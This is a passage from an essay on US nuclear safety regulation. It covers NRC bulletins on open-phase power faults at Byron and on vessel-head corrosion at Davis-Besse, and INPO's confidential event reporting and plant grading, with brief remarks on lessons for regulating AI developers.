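Engineers also knew what they had to do to end each shutdown, whether that was inspecting the welds, redoing the calculation or installing the equipment. The seismic orders had the best test for restarting, because the correct method already existed and anyone competent could check the result. The test for Rancho Seco was only a list of jobs, and completing them did not prove that the plant was safe enough.

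Most of the delay came before anyone understood the problem. Twenty weeks passed between the first telephone call about the seismic error and a reactor reaching cold shutdown, and the NRC did not learn what was wrong until a meeting 19 weeks in. Examining the computer program earlier would have saved months, while a faster legal procedure would have saved very little time.

The restart test is likely to be the hardest part to copy for AI. A regulator might show that several developers' models share a dangerous capability, but if no one can say what would make the models safe enough, a pause has no obvious end, and developers will have more reason to fight it from the start.

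### Why there have been so few since

The clearest later example, from the summer of 1983, also involved cracked pipes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* reported that the NRC had ordered five boiling-water reactors to shut within 30 days for inspection, after cracks had turned up in at least 11 others. An anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close* said the operators had repeatedly refused to close voluntarily. If so, the orders were a last resort, and other group shutdowns may be hard to find in the record because the companies agreed to them.

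The rarity may be partly because plants now have fewer undetected defects in common. From the mid-1970s the NRC had companies test their piping analysis programs on standard problems with known answers, a good way to catch the kind of error behind the 1979 orders. But shared defects have kept appearing. In 2006 inspectors at Wolf Creek in Kansas found flaws in welds made with an alloy that many other plants had used.

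The law is not much of an explanation either, because the NRC can still close plants at once when adequate protection requires it.

The biggest change is that the NRC and the industry got better at running plants safely with a known defect. After Wolf Creek, the agency had the affected plants monitor more closely for leaks, shut down at a lower leak rate and commit to inspecting the welds, according to Modern Power Systems. The industry had developed similar methods for cracked pipes in boiling-water reactors, including trained inspectors, ways to estimate how fast a crack would grow, and approved repairs. In January 1975 it had few of these, and shutting down to inspect was the obvious choice. Even in 1979, the NRC let most reactors with the seismic error keep running once it knew the extent of the error.

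Cost probably plays a part as well, though this is hard to prove. Even when the NRC is not allowed to consider cost, someone must judge how urgent a danger is, and Bradford's remark about Oconee suggests that the cost of a shutdown can affect that judgment. The NRC also gave plants more than four years to install the emergency equipment it ordered after Fukushima, although the commissioners considered that equipment necessary for adequate protection.

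## Two bulletins followed to the end: Byron and Davis-Besse

When a fault may exist at many plants, the NRC usually leaves them running, sends out a document and follows up on the answers. It took more than ten years to close Bulletin 2012-01, which concerned a fault in the outside power supply at the Byron plant in Illinois. Bulletin 2001-01, about cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, gave the most vulnerable plants less than five months to inspect. One of them was Davis-Besse, where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. Its owner negotiated a delay, and workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

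### A broken wire that the relays missed

The grid supplies a nuclear plant through three wires, called phases, whose voltages peak at slightly different moments. Large electric motors need all three. If one wire breaks (an "open phase"), a running motor draws more current through the other two and overheats until a protective device switches it off or its windings burn out.

On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the switchyard at Byron Unit 2, and one wire, phase C, came down. The reactor shut down automatically from full power. All four main coolant pumps and several pumps in the safety systems stopped.

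The emergency diesel generators should have taken over, but they start only when relays detect that the grid supply has failed. Byron's relays measured the voltage between phases A and B and between phases B and C. They acted only if both readings were low, so that one faulty relay could not cut off a healthy supply. Exelon, the plant's owner, explained the failure to the NRC in March in *Byron Station Single Phase Failure* (2012). A reading counted as low if it was below 69 percent of normal voltage. The reading between B and C fell to 59 percent, but the reading between A and B, where both wires were intact, was 101 percent. The safety equipment therefore stayed connected to the damaged supply.

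The operators found the problem after about eight minutes by switching a control-room display to the other pairs of phases. They disconnected the grid, and the diesels started. If they had taken a few more minutes, the seals on the main coolant pumps could have failed and let water escape from the reactor system.

Four weeks later, the same kind of insulator broke at Unit 1. This time the fault produced enough current to trip the switchyard's protection, and the diesels started as designed.

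An open phase is even harder to detect on a standby line carrying little current, because the transformer can re-create a voltage on the dead wire. Exelon calculated that in such a case all three voltage readings at Byron would be between 102 and 104 percent of normal. Information Notice 2012-03, which the NRC (2012) issued on 1 March, describes an earlier break at Beaver Valley in 2007 that nobody noticed for 26 days. Another, on a line serving FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point in 2005, lasted about three weeks. At South Texas in 2001, an open phase stopped three large water pumps, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand.

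The licensees had reported all these events to the NRC, but NRC staff later wrote that they had not known how much the flaw mattered for safety until Byron. Screening had missed a pattern, probably because most of the earlier events looked minor at the individual plants, where a backup line was out of service but had not been needed.

The Byron event was serious. The NRC's analysts put the chance that it would have led to core damage at about one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold for a full evaluation under LIC-401. This figure is the probability of core damage once such an event has begun, although Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists treated it as a yearly risk in *The NRC Seven* (2016).

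### What the bulletin found out

| Date | Step | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2012 | Phase C fails at Byron Unit 2 | |
| 3 February 2012 | Exelon voluntarily reports the design flaw at Byron and its sister plant, Braidwood | 4 days |
| 16 February 2012 | INPO tells its members to review the event | 17 days |
| 1 March 2012 | NRC information notice | 1 month |
| 27 July 2012 | Bulletin 2012-01 | 6 months |
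| 25 October 2012 | Answers due | 9 months |
| 26 February 2013 | NRC staff summarise the answers | 13 months |
| 9 October 2013 | Industry announces a voluntary programme, to finish by the end of 2017 | 20 months |
| 9 March 2017 | Commissioners tell staff to rely on the voluntary programme | 5 years |
| 31 October 2017 | NRC issues instructions for inspecting the permanent changes | Nearly 6 years |
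| 6 June 2019 | Industry adds an option to use an alarm instead of automatic disconnection | 7 years |
| 6 March 2023 | NRC closes the bulletin | 11 years |

In the bulletin, the NRC (2012) asked licensees to explain within 90 days how their relays would detect an open phase and what would happen if the relays failed to detect it. It also asked how each plant normally supplied its safety equipment and whether its procedures called for checking all three phases. A licensee that could not meet the 90-day deadline had 15 days to propose an alternative. The NRC requested no repairs and stated that it intended no backfit. The bulletin came six months after the Byron event, which was slow for a document meant to be urgent.

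The bulletin went to all 104 operating reactors and the holders of four licences for new ones, according to an NRC press release. Every owner replied that its relays were not specifically designed to detect a single open phase. NRC staff concluded that every operating plant was susceptible except Seabrook in New Hampshire, which had a different kind of switchyard and breaker protection. The bulletin worked very well as a way to find out how widespread the problem was, since nine months after the event the agency had the information to establish that almost the entire fleet shared the weakness unexpectedly found at one plant.

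### Ten years of repairs

In October 2013 the chief nuclear officers of the operating companies committed every plant to fixing the problem. Most chose to install an open phase isolation system, a device that detects a lost phase and disconnects the supply so that the diesels can start. No suitable system was on the market. Exelon had considered more than 30 possible designs by March 2012, and later offered details of its own solution to other owners for free.

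Meanwhile the NRC and the industry disagreed about whether plants were breaking any rule. The relevant rule requires a plant to have both outside and onsite power, and to minimise the chance that losing one source will take away the others. Exelon argued that the rule didn't require plants to detect a fault this subtle. NRC staff thought plants might not be complying.

If the plants were already in violation, the NRC could require repairs under the compliance exception to the backfit rule. But a plant whose power supplies do not meet the terms of its licence must normally restore them within a short time or shut down, so applying the staff's reading strictly could have shut down most of the fleet.

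Staff looked for a way to enforce the rule without those shutdowns. Lochbaum, citing unnamed sources, wrote that the agency's lawyers twice rejected draft requirements because they failed the backfit rule. In May 2016 staff told the CRGR that they planned to enforce current requirements, according to *Update on the NRC Seven* (Lochbaum, 2016). Two weeks later they asked the commissioners for an interim policy of not penalising certain violations while plants made repairs.

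The commissioners refused in March 2017. They described the violations as "purported" and told staff to check that licensees were carrying out the voluntary programme. If a licensee failed to do so, staff were to return with options for requiring it. Exelon had won an appeal over its pressurizer valves six months earlier, which may have made the commissioners wary of a similar argument about open phases.

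Seven NRC engineers had already petitioned the agency as private citizens in February 2016, asking it to order repairs or shut down the affected plants. Two of them, Roy Mathew and Gurcharan Matharu, had been the technical contacts for the 2012 information notice. They later objected that the NRC had never before resolved a safety issue through a voluntary industry programme. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *NRC Staff Raises Alarm on Widespread Nuclear Plant Design Flaw* (2020) says the agency had the authority to compel a solution while the industry followed a voluntary one.

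The NRC rejected the petition in December 2017. It relied on the answers to the bulletin, the industry's commitment and the temporary measures already in place, mainly better procedures and operator training. Inspectors had checked these measures at the plants by the end of March 2017. About half the affected reactors also had the new detection systems by then.

The decision contains some of the best evidence for the petitioners' side. In December 2015, workers on a routine walk-through at Oconee found open phases affecting two transformers. Control-room alarms had not warned the operators, because the standby line carried too little current for the relays to detect the fault. The NRC also estimated that, at the plants it had studied, an open phase raised the frequency of core damage more than tenfold if there was no isolation system. It concluded that visual checks of the switchyard would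 do little to reduce that risk. Refusing to shut down the fleet was reasonable, since trained operators could disconnect a bad supply from the control room, but training was a poor substitute for a detector when operators had no sign of a fault.

During trial running, some of the new detectors would have disconnected a supply that had no fault. The industry had already moved its completion date from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, and it now moved it to the end of 2019. In June 2019 it also gave plants the option of having the device sound an alarm and leaving operators to disconnect the supply, provided an analysis showed that the extra risk was small enough. About 65 percent of operating reactors adopted this option.

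NRC staff considered whether they could require automatic disconnection. In May 2020 they concluded that it would not make plants substantially safer, so it failed the test for a backfit. Most plants ended up with less than the agency had called for in the 2012 bulletin, where it wrote that the protection "must automatically initiate isolation" of a bad supply.

An alarm is probably good enough at most of these plants. Byron's operators found the fault in eight minutes without an alarm or a proper procedure, and unnecessary disconnections are a hazard because they take away a healthy source of power. How long the fix took is harder to defend. If the NRC had accepted an alarm and a written procedure in 2013, most plants could probably have finished years earlier, and those that wanted automatic disconnection could have added it later.

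### How the NRC closes a bulletin

Under the NRC's 2009 directive, the office responsible for closing out a bulletin plans how to evaluate the replies, decides whether to send inspectors, and tracks each recipient's status. Staff must explain their conclusions in enough detail for the public to judge them.

For the open-phase bulletin, the agency inspected the plants as well as reading the replies. It began with River Bend, Palo Verde, Byron and St. Lucie, which had four different detector designs. Inspectors from each region worked there with an electrical engineer from headquarters, and staff discussed the results with the industry at two public meetings in 2018. NRC's *Inspection of the Licensees' Implementation of Industry Initiative* (2026), the latest version of the instructions, tells inspectors to review calculations, test reports and procedures and to have an operator walk through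 the response to an alarm. They must also confirm that the licensee has added open-phase protection to the official description of its plant, which later inspectors can check the plant against.

The agency sent closure letters to individual licensees, many of them in 2021 and 2022. The NRC (2023) listed two exceptions in the Federal Register notice that closed the bulletin in March 2023. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia were new, so staff had approved their plans but would inspect the work later. Twelve other reactors had shut down permanently before dealing with the problem.

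The list of permanently closed plants includes Palisades, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, whose owners have since been working to restart them. The NRC has twice extended its inspection instructions to cover restarting reactors, most recently in August 2026. The commissioners had also told staff to add periodic checks to the routine inspection programme. Without these provisions, a restarted plant could have kept the flaw because it was closed while other owners were fixing it.

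Under the directive, the office that led the work does its own effectiveness review at closeout. It assesses whether the document communicated the concern well, whether it requested the right information or action, whether the recipients responded adequately, and whether their answers gave the agency enough to make a decision. The office does not have to find out whether the fault has recurred.

Bulletin 2012-01 would probably have done well on all four questions in February 2013, when staff finished summarising the plants' answers, even though hardly any plant had a permanent fix. A more useful review would also count how many plants had made a permanent fix, how long they took, and how many similar events had happened since.

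### From the cracks at Oconee to the hole at Davis-Besse

Dozens of vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid of a pressurized-water reactor (the vessel head). The nozzles contain the mechanisms that move the control rods. They also contain reactor water, which has boric acid dissolved in it to help control the nuclear reaction.

In early 2001, workers at Oconee Unit 3 found cracks running around some of the nozzles. A crack along the length of a nozzle normally causes a leak, but a crack around it can make the nozzle break off, leaving a hole through which the reactor loses its cooling water. In Bulletin 2001-01, issued that August, the NRC ranked plants by how likely their nozzles were to crack, based mainly on the age and temperature of the head. It asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait.

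| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2001 | Workers find cracks around nozzles at Oconee Unit 3 |
| 3 August 2001 | Bulletin 2001-01 |
| Autumn 2001 | FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asks to wait until the end of March 2002; NRC staff draft a shutdown order |
| Late 2001 | The NRC and FirstEnergy agree on mid-February |
| 31 December 2001 | The date in the bulletin passes |
| 16 February 2002 | Davis-Besse shuts down |
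| 7 March 2002 | Workers discover the cavity |
| 13 March 2002 | The NRC confirms in writing what FirstEnergy has promised to do |
| 18 March 2002 | Bulletin 2002-01, on corrosion of vessel heads |
| 9 August 2002 | Bulletin 2002-02, on inspection methods |
| 11 February 2003 | The NRC orders inspections at all pressurized-water reactors |
| March 2004 | The NRC allows Davis-Besse to restart |

The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant closed for its next refuelling. It argued that the head was safe. NRC staff concluded that the plant did not meet several of their safety criteria and drafted an order to shut it down. They then accepted a shutdown date about halfway between the dates the two sides wanted.

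When the inspection finally took place, workers found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid had leaked through the cracks and corroded the head's carbon steel, which was about six inches thick. Only the stainless steel lining was left beneath the cavity. Nuclear Engineering International put its thickness at 6.35 millimetres, or a quarter of an inch. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

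If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. An NRC spokesman told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool, though it would have been a significant challenge for them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, judged that the core would probably have melted if those systems had failed.

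The cavity was also evidence that an older request had not worked. In 1988, fourteen years earlier, the NRC had sent a generic letter asking owners of these reactors for programmes to find and deal with boric acid leaks, but it had not made sure that Davis-Besse was taking this precaution. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC's inspection team found FirstEnergy had not carried out its programme properly and had missed several chances to notice the corrosion, which had left evidence since at least 1998.

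### The argument over the delay

Two investigations criticised the NRC. Its Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, even though the NRC could act if it no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

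GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) focuses on how the NRC reached the decision. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so staff used guidance meant for deciding whether to approve licence changes. They did not always follow it and recorded little of their reasoning. The agency gave no rationale for more than a year. GAO could not tell how the plant came to meet the criteria it had initially failed, so it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

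The NRC's risk estimate did not support its case either. GAO's consultants found that staff had underestimated the risk and had not analysed the uncertainty in their estimate, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the figure of doubtful value. Even this low estimate was above the level of risk the agency generally accepts.

The NRC defended the decision. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the Inspector General's conclusion about money and maintained that staff had put safety first. The staff had judged that the nozzles would hold until February, and FirstEnergy had agreed to precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler. In May 2004 the NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report lacked a balanced perspective, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns.

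The agency's best defence is that its staff were deciding about cracked nozzles and did not know about the cavity. They had also received false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

But the agency had other evidence. Its resident inspectors knew of boric acid deposits on the head and in clogged air monitors, and during the refuelling in 2000 one of them saw a picture of the head covered in rust and acid. The inspectors did not recognise what these signs meant or fully report them. NRC staff also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so they inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

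NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, goes further than either investigation and argues from internal emails that the NRC knowingly broke its own safety policies. The missing records make this hard to settle. Staff clearly departed from their guidance, but it was written for a different kind of decision, so they could have done so in good faith. The Inspector General's conclusion is easier to believe, because a date halfway between two positions looks more like the result of bargaining than of engineering, although it did shorten the time at risk.

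### Two more bulletins and an order

In Bulletin 2002-01, the NRC asked every licensee of a pressurized-water reactor to report on the condition of its vessel head within 15 days and on its wider programme for controlling boric acid within 60. The results from other plants were much better, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In Bulletin 2002-02, issued in August, the NRC warned that looking at the head might not be enough to find cracks in the nozzles, and asked licensees about adding other methods, such as ultrasound.

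In February 2003 the NRC moved from requests to an order, which it sent to every licensee of this type of reactor. The order set inspection methods and frequency according to how susceptible each head was to cracking. The agency had taken about two years after the discovery at Oconee to impose a binding requirement, and it might well have taken longer without the cavity at Davis-Besse. In 2008 it replaced the order with a rule.

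GAO thought severe corrosion of another vessel head was unlikely after these measures. It was less confident about unrelated problems, because the NRC had not committed to checking whether its reforms worked. Earlier incidents at other plants had exposed some of the same weaknesses, including poor communication. Ader and colleagues noted in 2003 that the agency had also begun reviewing old generic communications to find any that needed more follow-up.

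### Deadlines, checks and money

Neither bulletin could impose a date for physical work. Bulletin 2001-01 let plants justify waiting past its date, and FirstEnergy used that option to gain 47 days. Bulletin 2012-01 set a firm date only for answers. The industry set the date for repairs, and work continued past the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019. The extra weeks at Davis-Besse were much more dangerous than most of the extra years spent on open-phase repairs, because Davis-Besse was running with a hole in its vessel head while the other plants had at least trained their operators. But nobody at the NRC knew about the hole in December 2001, and a firm date is most useful when nobody knows how bad the problem is.

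The NRC also checked the answers to the two bulletins very differently. At Davis-Besse, it relied on the owner's account of its past inspections when the owner had a strong reason to make them sound thorough. An inspector who compared that account with the photograph from 2000 could have raised the alarm. In the open-phase case, licensees had little to gain by hiding a flaw that nearly everyone shared, but the NRC still sent inspectors to look at the equipment. The inspections slowed the closeout but gave the agency much better grounds for believing that the plants had made the changes.

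The commercial pressure at Davis-Besse came from one company that wanted to avoid closing a few weeks early. FirstEnergy then lost two years of operation, so the delay was a bad decision even financially. With the open phases, the pressure came from the number of plants affected. If NRC staff insisted that almost every reactor in the country was violating its licence, they would raise the question of why the reactors were all still running. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty if it found a dangerous capability in every leading model, since a rule is much harder to enforce when it would stop every developer instead of just one. NRC staff openly proposed a temporary policy that would have treated the violations as real but given plants time to correct them. The commissioners rejected it, which avoided a confrontation with the industry but left unsettled whether the rule had ever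 required plants to detect an open phase.

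## How INPO shares events in confidence

INPO told its members to review the Byron event two weeks before the NRC issued its information notice. It used a private system that the industry built after Three Mile Island. Much as in the NRC's system, plants report what went wrong, a central staff picks out the events that matter to other plants, and warnings go back to every plant. But INPO shares its reports only with its members, and it doesn't have to meet the NRC's backfit test before expecting them to make changes.

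### What plants report

Members enter events in a database called the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS). INPO described the process in January 2025 in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States prepared for other countries to review under a treaty. Each report has one of three deadlines:

- prompt: a tentative record within six business days of discovering the event;
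- early: a tentative record within 30 days of discovery, or ten days after the end of that month;
- normal: a complete record within 90 days.

INPO's description doesn't give the criteria for choosing between them, which presumably depend on how serious the event is. Plants also send INPO routine operating data every month, and INPO passes some of it to the NRC so that licensees don't have to report it twice.

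The owner would not have to telephone the NRC about the invented relay failure, and its written report might arrive 60 days later. If the failure qualified for prompt reporting to INPO, other members could read a first account in little more than a week and check their own diesels. The NRC is faster for an emergency shutdown, because the licensee must telephone within four hours. If the NRC stops requiring calls for some kinds of events, as it has proposed, the first written account of some events may be an INPO report that the public cannot read.

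Reporting to INPO does not replace reporting to the NRC. If INPO learns that a member has broken a federal rule, it alerts the member's managers, and if they don't report the matter, INPO commits to making sure the NRC is told.

### How INPO screens events

INPO's staff screen each report when it arrives and analyse how significant it is. If the lessons apply widely, INPO may write a report for the whole industry. INPO does not publish thresholds like those in LIC-401, so outsiders can't tell how many events it sets aside or how serious they are.

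INPO's president, E. P. Wilkinson, explained the method in more detail in a letter to member utilities in December 1980, during the early days of SEE-IN. Dircks (1984), then the NRC's senior staff official, later released the letter under the Freedom of Information Act.

INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center reviewed reports from every plant. When they found a significant event, they posted a first notice on a computer network called NOTEPAD, where utilities could read it and point out mistakes. Analysts then studied the event in more depth and checked what the NRC, the reactor suppliers and others were already doing about it. Where necessary, they had the affected utility and the supplier help analyse the event and review the draft. They then sent out a Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER), colour-coded red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt or green for normal.

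This arrangement brought in the people who knew the equipment best. But it also let a company help write the account of its own mistake, which could make the account more accurate or more flattering.

NRC staff wanted a way to check SEE-IN because utilities would rely on it to meet a federal requirement. They suggested periodic inspections like those the NRC already made of suppliers. INPO objected that it was neither a licensee nor a contractor, and argued that the NRC could judge the programme by its results. INPO had groups that reviewed its technical work, but their members came from the utilities. When the NRC endorsed SEE-IN in March 1982, it called the programme acceptable "with no additional review required" and did not mention inspections.

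The open-phase events are a fair test of INPO's screening. American plants had several in the decade before Byron, yet almost the whole fleet was still vulnerable in 2012. Either INPO missed the pattern, as the NRC did, or it warned its members and they did too little. Its earlier reports are private, so outsiders cannot tell which. The NRC's screening has also failed, but auditors have been able to examine those failures and publish their findings.

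### Advisory and mandatory reports

INPO's older series included Significant Event Reports and SOERs. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the industry's international body, still uses both names. It describes its Significant Event Reports as advisory, meaning that members should review the lessons and act where they apply. A SOER contains recommendations that WANO expects members to carry out, and visiting teams check how well they have done so.

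According to Andersen's *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (2010), INPO renamed its SEE-IN programme INPO Operating Experience in 2010. INPO now issues INPO Event Reports at four levels.

| Level | Content | Recommendations | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant events, a critically important issue or a worsening trend | Yes | Evaluate the recommendations and act on them |
| 2 | An area of concern that applies widely and could affect safety or reliability | Yes | Evaluate the recommendations and act on them |
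| 3 | Important events and their lessons | No | Review, and act as appropriate |
| 4 | Notable trends in equipment failures, human error or other matters | No | Review, and act as appropriate |

INPO treats the recommendations at Levels 1 and 2 as mandatory standards. It writes them with its members' help, and its chief executive releases them. INPO writes many of them after several smaller events at different plants. In 2017 and 2018, for example, teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from other companies visited plants where fuel rods had recently failed. INPO reported the common causes in mid-2018. In 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a new standard for eliminating failures caused by debris.

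INPO evaluates each plant on site about every two years, and checks then whether the plant's response to each set of recommendations has been effective. A plant might therefore have a new recommendation for most of two years before INPO checks its response on site. INPO monitors the plant's performance data between visits, but may not be able to tell from the data whether the plant has changed its training or procedures.

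### One set of recommendations in practice

The best public evidence of how these checks work concerns Level 1 report 17-5, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*. INPO wrote it to reverse a worsening trend in mistakes by plant operators in 2016. The full recommendations are not public, but the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear plant owners that share services, has described how its members prepared for the check.

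In 2018 the alliance sent teams to eight of its nine plants to check whether the plants had fully carried out the recommendations. A manager from the South Texas plant led each visit, joined by an operations specialist and a training specialist from other plants and one person from the plant under review. The teams found recommendations that needed more work and gave each plant a written report. The alliance wanted to fix any problems before INPO or WANO arrived and graded a recommendation unsatisfactory.

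Three of the plants had since had their official evaluations, and none received an unsatisfactory grade on the report. All three believed they might well have received one without the practice visit. This is good evidence that the checks matter to plants. It also suggests that some plants had not fully done what INPO considered mandatory until an inspection was near.

The teams also objected to the sixth recommendation, which they thought conflicted with the method the industry uses to design its training programmes. The alliance's board raised this with INPO's leaders, who settled it "in the industry's favor", and the recommendation then took fewer hours of work to meet. The change may have been sensible, since a rule that conflicts with an established training method could do harm. But the companies subject to the standard negotiated the change in private, and the alliance did not publish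 the old or new wording.

INPO attributes a lasting improvement to the report and to more than 20 visits to plants that were contributing to the trend. It has not given the number of operator errors before and after, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the visits, or from the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a better one.

### The agreements with the NRC

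INPO puts its event reports on a secure website, and members may not pass them to anyone outside their companies. The NRC gets access through a series of agreements. In May 1980 the head of its AEOD office circulated a first draft, *Proposed Cooperative Agreement with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (Michelson, 1980), under which the two sides would build a common database, exchange completed analyses and send each other copies of their notices to plants. A final version took effect on 1 June 1981, according to *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* (Dircks, 1981).

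In a new agreement of October 1988, the NRC promised to make "reasonable efforts" to check INPO's reports before issuing an information notice about an event at a particular plant. Staff would consider whether the NRC notice was still needed and, if so, whether it was technically accurate. INPO promised to do the same with NRC notices before issuing its own reports. If either side found an error in the other's work, it would normally tell the other before publishing its own version. The agreement was not legally binding.

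The promise saved the NRC some work, but it kept some warnings from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that in about two years the agency had dropped some 12 notices because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16 of the notices it would otherwise have sent. Much of the factual information was already public in licensee event reports, but the public could not see that NRC staff thought the problem might exist at other plants.

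GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already reported on the same subject, and the agency's chairman agreed that July. After a revision in 1993, NRC staff still had to look at INPO's reports, but only for extra technical information. In 1999 Travers estimated that the agency was producing about four duplicate notices a year, which required about 0.3 of a full-time post. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that utilities had to respond to both versions. The duplication was probably a greater burden on the industry than on the NRC, but four extra documents a year seems a small burden in return for keeping the public informed.

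NRC staff would have preferred INPO to publish its reports, and in February 1999 INPO said it was willing to explore the idea. INPO's reports were still private under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007). The NRC shared them with its staff on its internal network and treated them as confidential commercial information. The NRC could consider an INPO report when deciding whether to issue its own notice, but the report could not be its only reason for not issuing one.

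The 2007 agreement also provided for regular telephone calls about recent events. INPO would tell NRC staff which events it considered significant and what reports it was preparing. The NRC would tell INPO about its own planned documents only if it had already made that information public, which kept the industry from getting an early look at the regulator's plans. The two sides could discuss facts on these calls but not policy.

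Access to INPO's evaluations of individual plants was more restricted. NRC inspectors could read them at the plant and NRC managers at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The two organisations have since renewed the agreement, and by June 2023 they were working under a version dated 1 December 2022, according to Miller's *Coordination Meeting on Training-Related Issues*.

### The same system abroad

WANO works through four regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, which serves all American nuclear utilities as well as companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. It collects event reports from these members for WANO and passes on what WANO has learned from plants elsewhere.

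To help plants use its reports, WANO gives members training slides and guides with each SOER. According to Dixon (2016), in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris*, the Paris centre holds a workshop six months after a new SOER comes out to explain what each recommendation requires, and someone who helped write the report attends. WANO also produces briefing sheets for crews about to start a particular job, with lessons from earlier events and questions to discuss.

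One of these workshops was about SOER 2015-1, *Safety Challenges from Open Phase Events*, which deals with the type of fault that occurred at Byron. Members had to carry out its recommendations, and review teams checked each one. WANO keeps its reports on its members-only website, however, so the public knows the SOER's subject but not whether WANO recommended automatic disconnection, an alarm or only better procedures.

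The SOER came about three years after Byron. Asking operators in many countries to make changes evidently took much longer than warning American ones.

National security rules also limit what INPO can share. Its policy is to give WANO all its event reports, but it says increasingly complex American export controls have restricted this sharing in recent years. An international body for AI developers could face the same problem, because a government might not want details of a dangerous capability to leave the country.

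### How the two channels compare

INPO seems to be faster than the NRC with ordinary events. In June 1989 the Brunswick plant in North Carolina lost outside power because of poor maintenance and training. INPO issued a report in September, while NRC staff identified a need for a notice only in December. In February 1990 INPO published a report on badly adjusted relief valves while NRC staff were still drafting theirs. GAO was describing cases in which INPO reported first, so these examples don't show how often it does. But Byron followed the same pattern, and INPO has the advantage of not needing clearance from government lawyers or the White House. The NRC can be quick in a crisis, as it was after the discovery at Davis-Besse in 2002.

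It is harder to say which channel is more candid. INPO argues that people speak frankly only if they trust it to keep their comments private and use them constructively. That is plausible, especially for mistakes that would embarrass a colleague or invite a lawsuit. A watchdog group compared INPO's confidential plant inspections with the NRC's public reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. It found that INPO had identified a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. This is weak evidence about event reports, because the study concerned inspections, and INPO looks for shortcomings that break no federal rule. Comparing what the two bodies wrote about the same events would be a better test. NRC staff who can read both sets of reports could do this and publish the overall result without revealing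 INPO's text.

INPO has more detail about equipment than the NRC does. The NRC has long used INPO's databases of component failures, which suggests that its own reports leave some of this detail out. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan, mostly from American utilities and usually for 18 to 24 months, so they are likely to know how a crew actually does a job and why it might skip a step. But the NRC can better check whether a company's account is true, because it can send inspectors with legal powers and demand answers under oath.

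INPO's reports and the NRC's notices both reach every American company with an operating reactor. INPO also reaches suppliers that take part in its programmes and, through WANO, operators in other countries. But it cannot send its reports to a start-up that has chosen not to join, and it does not share them with people who live near a plant. Those start-ups and residents can read the NRC's notices, and so can researchers who might notice something the industry has missed.

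Unlike the NRC, INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over utilities, as GAO noted. Its Level 1 recommendations bind members only because the companies' chief executives have agreed to let INPO hold them to its standards, and ratings and insurance add pressure to comply. Yet INPO often asks for more than the NRC does. A licensee can decline what the NRC requests in a bulletin, but if it ignores a Level 1 recommendation, it can expect a visiting INPO team to mark it down.

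INPO can therefore press for changes that the NRC would struggle to justify as backfits, such as a cheap improvement to training that reduces risk only slightly. It could also later drop such a standard without telling the public.

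## Why operators follow INPO, and what secrecy costs

INPO has no legal power over its members, but they mostly follow its recommendations. The members' chief executives see the grades INPO gives each other's plants, their insurer uses the same grades, and the NRC accepts INPO's judgement of their training. The NRC may also step in if a member ignores a warning. All of these pressures were tested in the 1980s at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a case that is unusually well documented because INPO's confidential letters about it later became public.

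### Grades in a closed room

After the 2010 oil spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO's grading worked at the time. A team of about 20 people, two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4.

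Each year INPO's president took the chief executives of the 26 nuclear companies into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One former chief nuclear officer compared being named there to winning an Academy Award.

This puts the person who controls the plant's budget under pressure from people who run similar plants and can recognise a weak excuse. They can also lend staff to a struggling plant. But the same executives hold most of the seats on INPO's board, and their companies fund it. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million for each reactor. The executives have equally good reasons to be strict with one another in private and to keep the results confidential.

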